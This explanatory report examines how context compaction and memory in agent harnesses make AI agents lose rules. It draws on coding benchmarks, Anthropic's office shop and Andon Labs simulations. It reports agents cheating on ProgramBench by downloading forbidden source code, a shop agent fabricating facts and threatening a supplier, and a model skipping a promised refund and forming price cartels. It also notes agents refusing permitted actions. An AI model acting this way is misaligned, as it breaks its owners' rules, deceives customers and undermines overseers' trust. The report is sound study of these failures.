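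The harness still supplies the summarizer's prompt. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, most of which ask for decisions and next steps. A summarizer that follows such a prompt may add its own plans. In one example, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed sending the movie list as the next step, and the agent sent every title it had found. After compaction, the agent couldn't tell the summarizer's plan from a fact its environment had established.

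A model might also summarize badly only because another model produced the history, in which case swapping models would exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues checked this with research sessions generated by gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss-120b summarized its own sessions using Anthropic's prompt, only 8.4% of the rules survived, so a mismatch between models can't be the main reason for the losses. Two smaller models from other families did even worse on the same sessions.

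Training may make models habitually omit rules from their summaries. Some developers now train agents on long tasks that include writing their own summaries. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the reward in such training usually depends on whether the whole task succeeded, which gives only indirect feedback on each summary. Suppose an agent has to fix a program without touching a certain folder, and the grader checks only whether the program works. Omitting the restriction from a summary doesn't lower the agent's reward, and may even raise it if the forbidden folder offers a shortcut. Models trained this way would probably keep whatever helps them finish and lose restrictions that the grader ignores. A developer could test this prediction by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for broken rules, and comparing their summaries.

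### Why breaking an unseen rule is not defiance

Once the rule is gone from the context and no file contains it, the model is in nearly the same position as one that never received it. In Chen's data, agents broke the rule in 38% of episodes when the summary had dropped it and in 47% when they had never received it. The gap could come from traces of the rule in the summaries or from a different mix of models in the two groups.

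Defiance requires the agent to break a rule that is in its context. Chen found no such case, but the Tencent group did. In an earlier part of its study, which covered six other kinds of work, agents overstepped in 28 of 300 runs (9%) with the rules intact and a forbidden tool available. For judging what models are disposed to do, these runs deserve more attention than the hundreds with a missing rule. They still don't establish defiance, because a model can overlook a rule in its context.

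Ying and colleagues use "loss of control" for all of these outcomes and define it by effects on the environment, without assuming anything about the agent's reasoning. An agent that ignores an order therefore gets the same label as one that never saw it. This makes sense for measuring damage, but it means the 62% is not evidence that models are rebellious.

The summarizer sees the rule, so in principle it could deliberately leave it out to avoid being bound by it. The summary alone wouldn't show whether the omission was deliberate or careless. The results don't require this explanation, though, because agents broke the rules just as readily when human researchers had written the summaries.

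The models are still partly at fault. An agent can ask before it suspends accounts or changes a live system, and hy4-preview did so in most of its runs without seeing an instruction to. The other models showed poor caution, which a developer could train against.

### LangGraph, LangMem and AutoGen

A harness that a researcher builds for an experiment may be worse than the ones people use. Chen therefore repeated the test with components from three popular frameworks, each in batches of 20 runs:

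| Framework component | Model | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, with a summarizing step | DeepSeek-V4 | 65% |
| LangMem's summarizer | DeepSeek-V4 | 95% |
| LangMem's summarizer | GLM-5.1 | 70% |
| AutoGen's message buffer | DeepSeek-V4 | 100% |

With only 20 runs, the true rate behind the 65% could easily be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Most of the tests also used a single model, so the table shows that the failure occurs in real frameworks but not how common it is.

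The most informative result is for GLM-5.1, which had no violations after compaction in Chen's own harness but a 70% violation rate with LangMem. The model's good record evidently depended on how the harness prompted for summaries and how much space it allowed for them. A buyer who chose GLM-5.1 for that record could have lost the benefit by installing a different memory component.

AutoGen's buffer keeps the most recent messages and discards the rest, without using a summarizer. An early rule therefore always disappears, and the software alone causes the loss.

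Where the owner puts the rule also matters in AutoGen. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded sessions from AutoGen and from OpenHands, a coding harness, while simulating increasing pressure on the context. Rules in the protected system section always survived. When the same rules were in the ordinary history, the frameworks discarded them, weakened them or kept them only by exceeding the budget. None of the original sessions had come close to overflowing, and the fullest used about 11% of the space available for its history. The replay shows what these frameworks do under pressure, but not how often their users encounter it.

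### Re-inserting the rule

Chen's fix, constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a separate buffer, much like the list that Wang and colleagues attached after the summary. The harness restores the rules word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still there. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. The rule took about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history.

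Chen tested whether reminding agents of what is forbidden makes them refuse too much, using permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of 84 permitted actions. Agents with the rule in the full history completed 90% and refused the rest, so some of their perfect compliance in the main experiment may have been general caution. The pinned rule seems to have helped agents distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

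A simpler repair is to always keep the oldest turn when compacting the context. This method had no violations, compared with 26% for ordinary summaries and 38% for keeping only recent messages. It worked because the rule was in the oldest turn, so it would not protect a rule that the owner added later.

Pinning requires the harness to recognize rules. Chen limits the method to rules that someone could quote, which excludes those an owner only implied. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), which also re-inserts rules after compression, uses headings such as "Rules" or "Safety" in an agent's configuration to decide which rules apply everywhere. This is reasonable for a tidy configuration file but doesn't help with an instruction typed into a chat.

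Re-insertion may be useful even when nothing has removed the rule. Gamage restored compliance with formatting rules, without retraining, by repeating them before compliance had dropped too far. In Chen's tests of deliberate attacks, hostile text in an agent's context could increase violations in every model tested, and pinning stopped most but not all of these attacks.

The buffer can also outgrow its space. One pinned rule among 15 others still worked in Chen's test, but a large company might have hundreds. Santos-Grueiro examined 48 cases in which the rules competed for too little space. In 25 of them, a harness that re-inserted as many active rules as it could went ahead with an incomplete set and gave no warning. When the harness first checked whether the complete set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases. The agent then sits idle until its owner shortens the rules or makes more room.

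## Hours-long coding runs: lost rules, and cheating that came first

Chen and the Tencent group tested agents on short simulated tasks. Salle and colleagues looked for the same loss of rules in coding runs by frontier models in OpenCode, which can last for hours. They kept the harness fixed and varied the model and the method of compaction. Many summaries omitted the rules against cheating, and some agents cheated. The order of events shows that the omissions did not cause the cheating for one model, but it doesn't establish whether they did for two others.

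### Three rules against copying

The tasks come from the benchmark *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). An agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the two programs. The originals are open-source, so an agent with internet access could download the original source code.

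Salle and colleagues mainly used two tasks, based on the command-line file managers broot and nnn. In the prompt, they told the agent not to copy the original program's code or binary into its submission, use the internet, or wrap the original or derive its own program from it. Reward hacking means scoring well through a forbidden or unintended shortcut, such as breaking these rules.

These rules appeared only once, in the first user message. At each compaction, OpenCode replaced the whole history with a summary, so a rule stayed in the context only if the summary included it.

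### What the summaries lost

Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary still stated each rule:

| Agent and summarizer | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three | Summaries missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 99% |

One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed closely. In most of their disagreements, the judge counted a rule as kept and the researcher did not, so the judge probably undercounted lost rules slightly.

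The models dropped these rules even though OpenCode's summarization prompt explicitly asks for constraints that should persist.

The average number of rules missing from a summary grew over a run, from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the 30th. Nothing in this setup restores a lost rule, because each summary is based on the previous one and the work since then, the user never writes again, and the rules aren't in any file the agent could reread.

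Part of the growth comes from the mix of models. When OpenCode compacted at 160,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28, so the later figures come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. The losses also slow down. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules and the tenth still had 36%, compared with about 2% if every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first. With some models, a rule that survives the first summary seems fairly safe.

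### Cheating before the first compaction

To find out when the cheating began, the researchers took the evidence from each run that their judge had flagged, such as a command that downloaded broot's source code. They located the earliest piece in the log and counted the compactions before it:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Began before any compaction | Began after a summary with the rule | Began after a summary without it | Unclear |
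|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

In 10 of the 12 runs where Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so while the original prompt was still in its context, typically within the first 30 or so steps of about 1,400. The context had not yet been summarized, so a summary can't have caused these early violations. Distance from the rules is also an unlikely cause, because the context was still short for these runs.

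The paper's main text says that reward hacking began before the first compaction, without limiting the claim to one model. The breakdown in its appendix supports this only for Opus 4.6. The GPT models nearly always started later, usually after a summary that lacked the rule they broke. But if GPT-5.4 had cheated at random moments in a run with 15 compactions, only about one violation in 16 would have come before the first compaction. Its summaries also lost rules so often that most violations would have followed a summary with missing rules anyway.

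Yang and colleagues also saw agents cheat in a different, deliberately minimal harness. When they allowed internet access but prohibited cheating in the system prompt, a panel of nine AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21%, and GPT-5 mini on 1%. The choice of model therefore made a large difference within the same harness.

Some of these cases are ambiguous. The judges disagreed with one another on 57% of Opus 4.6's tasks, often about whether an agent was allowed to read the code of third-party libraries already on its disk. An agent that read that code may have misunderstood the rule. Downloading the original program is harder to excuse. It breaks a rule in the agent's context, but it doesn't show that the agent meant to defy its instructions.

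The software still made cheating possible. Agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark kept finding ways around the written rules, such as getting the source code through a package manager, so the researchers eventually cut off internet access.

### Which way the cause runs

For the GPT models, lost rules might still have contributed. Salle and colleagues examined 60 runs that had no violation before the first compaction, checking what agents did after each of the 1,660 summaries in those runs. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations involved the internet rule, which agents broke in 1.8% of cases when it was dropped and 0.9% when it was kept.

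Cheating could also cause an agent to leave rules out of its summaries. The researchers point out that an agent in the middle of a forbidden download may have little reason to write "no internet access" in its summary. This can't explain most of GPT-5.3-Codex's early losses, because its first summaries already lacked more than one rule on average, and none of its violations on broot and nnn began before a compaction. It could explain some of the later losses.

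Two experiments would help separate these possibilities. The first would rerun the agent from many saved summaries, with and without the missing rule. Restoring the rule eliminated the violations in *Governance Decay*, but there the user had asked for the forbidden act. On ProgramBench, the agent cheats without being asked, and much less often, so reliably detecting a difference between rates of 1.8% and 0.9% would take roughly 2,500 compactions in each group.

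The second experiment would test the opposite direction, whether cheating leads the summarizer to omit the internet rule. Researchers would give the same summarizer two versions of a history, one with a forbidden download and one with honest work in its place. If summaries of the first version omitted the rule more often, cheating would be a cause of the omission. Having a different model summarize the same histories would show whether the effect depends on the summarizer having done the cheating itself.

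### Why task scores hide the loss

A company that looked only at benchmark scores would probably have missed all this. Scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed as the researchers moved the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk. After compaction, an agent can reread its code and run the tests it wrote to see what remains to be done. The benchmarks' tests don't check whether the agent followed the rules, and copied code may pass more of them than honest work.

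When the researchers gave every rule-breaking run a score of zero, runs without compaction averaged 0.03 below the mean for their task, those with four to seven compactions 0.14 below, and those with 32 or more 0.28 below. The unadjusted scores stayed within 0.07 of the mean in every group. These results don't show that compaction caused the violations, because longer runs have both more compactions and more time to cheat, and each group contained only a few violations.

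Scores can also miss other changes in behavior. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks with and without compaction. Compaction changed average accuracy by at most two percentage points in each of three groups of models, but agents in all three groups repeated identical actions more often. In one run, GPT-5.5 recorded the correct answer by its ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

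### What real users lose

In real coding sessions, unlike in benchmarks, users add instructions as they go. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Salle and colleagues sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction and used a model to extract 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction happened. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge from another company.

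This is far better than the 17% average that Wang and colleagues found for inserted rules, but their rules were unrelated to the surrounding work. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions described features to build, which a summarizer has every reason to mention. The losses were concentrated elsewhere:

| Kind of instruction | Invented example | Lost from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
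| What to build | "Show a warning when the disk is nearly full" | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Stop for my review after each phase" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the login code" | 36.8% |

If a summary omits the disk warning, the agent may find it in the code it has already written. But the agent can't tell from untouched login code whether the user prohibited changes to that code or never mentioned it.

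Half of the instructions that the summary dropped never became relevant again. Of those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 kept instructions that became relevant again (19%). This difference could also be due to chance. The gap was wider for instructions about how to work, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 kept ones, but these numbers are tiny.

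Compaction may account for only a small share of the rules that coding agents break. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, 38% of which involved a violation of an explicit constraint. GPT-5.4 classified the cause as lost context in 4.3% of all episodes and as failure to follow a clearly received instruction in 36.5%.

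These attributions are rough. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' label for the cause only 72% of the time, and a chat log doesn't show whether a developer's instruction was still in the model's context. Most of the sessions were also short, with a median of three to five user messages for the most common agents, so few probably reached compaction.

### Rules that weaken while still in the context

Lost rules also have an alternative explanation, since a model can become less likely to follow an old rule that is still in its context. Gamage tested this in 4,416 trials of the debugging session. Early on, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules (three requirements and five prohibitions). After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against the rules.

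Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points kept falling after turn 16 and reached 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's compliance fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, although it always included the required incident number. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer, but keep following requirements.

The results for individual rules are less consistent. Mistral also used forbidden code blocks more often as the session got longer, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher. Qwen left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. The type of rule may therefore matter less than how strongly the rule conflicts with a model's habits, though results for each rule exist for only four of the 12 models.

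Factors other than length are also possible causes. Once a model has used bullet points, its earlier answers become examples for it to imitate. Gamage also added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, and Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%. In two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length had a much smaller effect than the cloud-computing ones, so the content of the added text mattered as well as its length.

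In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with a rule in the project's instruction file to begin every function with a certain comment. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 69% after ten more functions (the odds would fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.25 to 1, since $4 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 2.25$).

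This rule was a requirement, so the decline doesn't fit Gamage's contrast between requirements and prohibitions. Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis. The type of task made a bigger difference. Compliance was 45% when agents reworked an existing sidebar and 71% when they built a new dashboard.

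A model may still state a rule correctly after it has stopped following it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) split conversations into two branches at the same point, asking the model to restate the user's rule in one and giving it the next task in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had failed to apply. Average performance hardly fell with length, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for a large share of the failures. These were short conversations rather than coding runs, but they show that being able to recite a rule is poor evidence that an agent will follow it.

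The rule's influence may have weakened as the context grew, which could explain the three GPT-5.3-Codex runs in which cheating began after a summary that still contained the rule. A fresh summary puts the rule back into a short context, but up to 380,000 tokens can then accumulate before the next summary. Compaction might help a rule that survives it by bringing the rule closer to the agent's current work. GPT-5.4's million-token window would allow a direct test comparing runs that continue with the full history, with a summary that contains the rules, and with a summary that lacks them. If agents with the full history cheated as often as those without the rules, keeping the rules in the context would not be enough to prevent cheating.

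## Anthropic's office shop: notes, missing tools and a model eager to please

After compaction, a coding agent can reread its code to see what it has done, but an agent that runs a shop has to keep track of prices, promises and account details, many of which come up only in conversation. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put such an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes many of the agent's mistakes to the software around the model, and some to the way Anthropic had trained it.

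### What the agent had to work with

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the system prompt, which told the agent that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to answer customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees.

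The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout and send email to request restocking or contact wholesalers. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. The agent also had a tool for keeping notes, because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window.

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say in Latent Space's 2026 podcast interview *Reality* that they built the first version of the shop in about three days. They reused most of the code from Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, which gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. If the shop kept that setting, the agent could use older information only if it had written it down and later looked it up.

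The harness had no customer database, no display of what the agent had paid for each item, and no way to create payment links or set reminders.

### Four mistakes

Customers paid through Venmo, and for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up. The real account name may have dropped out of its context, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the name was in the prompt, the notes or the recent messages. A missing name would explain why the agent couldn't give the right account, but not why it invented one instead of asking.

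Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines and six models, describes the same ambiguity. Agents sometimes gave customers false information because the correct facts no longer fitted in the context or because they hadn't used a tool to check. Better memory would not have prevented other fabrications. When someone from Andon Labs asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b who on its team ensured fair prices, it described a pricing team that didn't exist. When asked for names, it wrote in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate any, then gave four. Sonnet 3.7 may also have tended to fill gaps, in which case the invented account required both that tendency and a missing fact.

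After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others began ordering metal cubes. The agent quoted prices without doing any research and sold many cubes for less than it had paid. Showing the agent its purchase costs would probably have helped. But it could already have checked prices with web search, which it used well to find suppliers, so a prompt that required a price check might have been enough.

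Missing tools are an even weaker explanation for a related mistake. A customer pointed out that the agent was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free. The agent did not change the price, although it had the relevant fact in the conversation.

An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up about 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Memory loss is a plausible explanation, because a decision made on Slack would eventually leave the agent's context. Anyone with the logs could check whether the decision was still in its context when it issued the next code.

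The agent most likely gave in to requests for discounts because training had made it eager to please, not because it forgot its instructions. Andon Labs found all its agents sycophantic and saw them give discounts despite explicit instructions not to. One running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The company doesn't say where it put the instructions against discounts, so they may have dropped out of some agents' context. Reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped, so recent text in the context could counteract the habit. Forgetting is probably one reason the correction didn't last.

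On March 31 the agent described a conversation about restocking that never happened, with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When an employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address, to sign its contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model couldn't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

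The agent's notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, the agent was told there that it had been modified to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

The note came after the false claims, so it can't have caused them, and it may have helped to end the episode. The note-taking tool worked as designed, but it saved a false note that the model had written. Such notes can mislead an agent in later sessions, as memory files did in the AI Village, a public experiment with long-running agents.

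Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive". For example, the company had told the agent it was communicating by email when it was really using Slack. That might have contributed to the confusion, but Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. Replaying the days before March 31 with an accurate description of the setup would test whether the deception was a cause, which a single episode can't show.

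### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic thinks it very likely that many of the mistakes happened because the agent needed more scaffolding, mainly more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. It also speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made the agent far too willing to grant requests. Anthropic based these judgments on observing the shop and did not repeat any of the situations with a different prompt or tool.

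The two explanations overlap, because the first remedy Anthropic suggests for the model's trained willingness to please is stronger prompting. If a stronger prompt stopped the discounts, the original prompt would be one of their causes, but the model would still have that willingness.

A model can be partly at fault even when the software has a clear flaw. On a later machine, the harness showed the agent only the names of Slack users. Pranksters created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The order failed only because a human had to approve purchases. No model could reliably have told the two accounts apart, but a more skeptical model would have questioned selling a MacBook for $5, no matter who asked.

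### Phase two changed almost everything

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), published in December, describes a much better business. The agent reliably found products, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, even as the shop expanded to New York and London. Several changes could have contributed:

| What changed | First-phase problems it might have reduced |
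|---|---|
| Model: Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | All of them |
| Instructions: check prices and delivery times before quoting | Sales below cost |
| Tools: purchase costs, web browser, customer database, payment links, reminders | Sales below cost, invented account, forgotten decisions |
| Roles: a CEO agent and a merchandise agent | Discounts, overload |
| Context: separate branches for different Slack threads | Mixed-up or forgotten orders |
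| Customers: less interest in pressing for deals | Discounts |

The founders described the context change in an interview with Latent Space; the rest of this account comes from Anthropic. Anthropic ranks the required checks among its most effective changes. That is plausible because quoted prices and delivery times rose, as one would expect, but a newer model might have used the same search tools more carefully without being told. Anthropic also kept adjusting the system and says the phases were not clearly separated.

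If the model, instructions, tools and roles can each be old or new, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible shops. Comparing the first shop with the last covers only two of them. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new harness and Sonnet 4.5 with the old one, for similar customers, would at least have separated the model's contribution from the harness's. It would also have shown whether the new tools helped only a model good enough to use them.

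Discount figures alone give a misleading picture of the CEO agent, Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop agent gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. Seymour rejected more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its CEO.

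Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, with a prompt that told it to put profit first. Petersson recalls prompting it "super hard to be super capitalistic", but the two agents kept talking each other into exceptions. He hypothesizes that their long exchanges filled the context with their own words and brought out their trained helpfulness. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Either a shared disposition or copying each other's tone could explain this. More aggressive prompting eventually reduced both the rambling and the unwise discounts.

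The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim to be voting on behalf of a whole department. The models lacked either relevant knowledge or suspicion, and Anthropic again suspects that their training to be helpful is the cause. Memory doesn't explain these errors, because the dubious proposals were in the messages the agent was answering.

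Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases. If both setups had used the same model, the test would have isolated the effect of the harness, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did and doesn't compare the results. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory.

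### Later shops and radio stations

Andon Labs' businesses in 2026 have mostly been demonstrations, and the company has made little attempt to vary one part at a time. Backlund told Latent Space that it had explored different arrangements of agents "almost too little". He also said that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius was better at avoiding low quotes and had less need for a CEO to restrain it. This suggests that the model mattered, although nobody has published a comparison that kept the harness fixed.

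The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each the same starting prompt, a $20 budget and full control of a radio station. The results ranged from competent to unhinged. Each model ran only one station, so some of that range could be chance. Even two copies of the same model can behave differently after different early choices or with different listeners.

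A case at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna on Claude Sonnet 4.6, points more directly to memory as a cause. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit, and Luna recommended parting ways.

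The policy was evidently still in storage, so the failure was in looking it up. But in its message the lab both restored the policy and hinted that the worker's job was in question. Reluctance to upset an employee could also explain the months of leniency. A controlled re-run would put the policy into Luna's context without asking about the worker's fit.

### Did the simulated agents fail when their memory filled up?

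*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides better evidence on memory because Andon Labs could run the same simulated business many times. It was published in February 2025, shortly before the office shop opened. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2 and ordered products by email. It could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and use a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries and a searchable database. Runs lasted up to 2,000 messages, and five were planned per model.

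The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But every model had runs that broke down, usually from the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, the agents treated the error as a crisis, though a person would probably have just checked again later. One Sonnet run declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as cybercrime. An o3-mini run began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages.

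The researchers compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its 30,000-token window filled up:

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
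| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |

The correlation between the two days is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits. The low correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum scores are also identical, which suggests that its row comes from a single run.

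The higher figure doesn't show that full windows caused the failures either. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day will fill its window later, and it may keep selling until a later date just because it gets through more days. The averages also obscure differences between runs, since one of Sonnet's runs sold nothing. Comparing the date the window filled with the date sales stopped in each run would be more informative.

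The order of events is also ambiguous. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the window was full, when their input was no longer growing. That counts against the idea that growing input caused them to stop. But the harness starts discarding old messages once the window is full, so stopping afterward would fit the idea that lost information was the cause. Only the two models that stopped earlier, on average, are hard to explain that way.

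### Larger and smaller memories

A second experiment varied how much history the agents kept. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three context window sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens), and the agents with larger windows did worse. If forgetting had been the main problem, the larger windows should have helped. The agents with small windows didn't compensate by taking more notes, since all three groups used memory tools about equally.

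This is the strongest evidence against the idea that memory alone explains the failures, although it comes from one fairly weak model with highly variable results. The usual trigger, misreading a recent delivery email, is further evidence because the agent had the information and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Neither finding rules out the context as a cause. A longer history may have distracted the model, which would mean the agent had too much text rather than too little. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar test with online stores, is built on the premise that long contexts degrade well before they overflow. In their interview with Latent Space, the founders recalled very full context windows "crashing" models as almost the main lesson of Vending-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with their paper's conclusion. The 30,000-token window was also far below the 100,000 or more tokens the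 tested models could accept.

The context may also have prolonged a breakdown that began with a misreading. Once Sonnet had declared its business dead, each refusal to continue became part of the input for the next step, while the evidence that the business was fine dropped out of the context window. Researchers could test this by restarting a derailed run from the same day with the refusals removed. If the agent resumed trading, its earlier refusals would be a cause of the continued failure.

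Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never retrieved one, so the notes couldn't help it. *AhaBench* (2026) avoids this problem in its vending simulation by including up to eight recent summaries in every request. Varying that number while keeping the model fixed would measure how much the summaries help, without relying on the agent to look them up.

### What newer versions found

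Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. Petersson and Backlund say that current models last the whole year, whereas early ones broke down sooner. They had also improved the harness, so, as with the two phases of Project Vend, comparing the versions can't separate the effect of better models from that of a better harness. They think developers had not yet trained models for long contexts when the first version came out. If so, training partly explains both the early breakdowns and the later improvement.

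In the new version, every model gets the same simple harness and prompt, which makes differences between models easier to interpret. The founders accept that these differences could still reflect how well each model suits the harness. Separate experiments study that effect by running one model in several harnesses.

Andon Labs now worries about problems that look less like forgetting. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and never paid it. Its reasoning included the line "I could skip the refund entirely since every dollar matters", so the customer's request was plainly in its context. It also organized price cartels in a version of the simulation where agents compete. Petersson told Latent Space that later Claude models behaved in similar ways over roughly ten runs each, while recent OpenAI and Google models almost never did.

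The prompt still made a difference. In tests on models the founders don't name, the misconduct stopped when the prompt said that only ethical conduct would count toward the score, and softer wordings reduced it to varying degrees. The misconduct got worse when the prompt told the agent it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody.

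## The AI Village: memory files that carry errors from one session to the next

Claudius's confusion ended soon after it wrote its false note. In the AI Village, some wrong notes have stayed in agents' prompts for much longer, and other agents have built on them. The research initiative AI Digest, which tracks AI capabilities, has run the Village since April 2, 2025, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other companies. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own computer with internet access, and the agents pursue long-term goals together in a group chat. They have raised money for charity, run merchandise stores and started blogs. The public can read their chat, reasoning and memory files, so outsiders can sometimes trace a false claim back to its origin.

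### Forty actions, then a note

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the cycle from an outside observer's point of view. A session starts with a prompt containing the agent's identity, tools, goal, memory file, recent chat and a limited history of its computer use. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After about 40 actions, the harness prompts it to consolidate, which means saving what it will need and starting a new session.

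Staff told the agents in the opening message of AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) that an agent normally appends to its memory file and rewrites it only when the file exceeds the maximum length. Gemini 3.1 Pro later discovered that there was also a minimum length, when the harness rejected a rewrite of under 7,500 characters.

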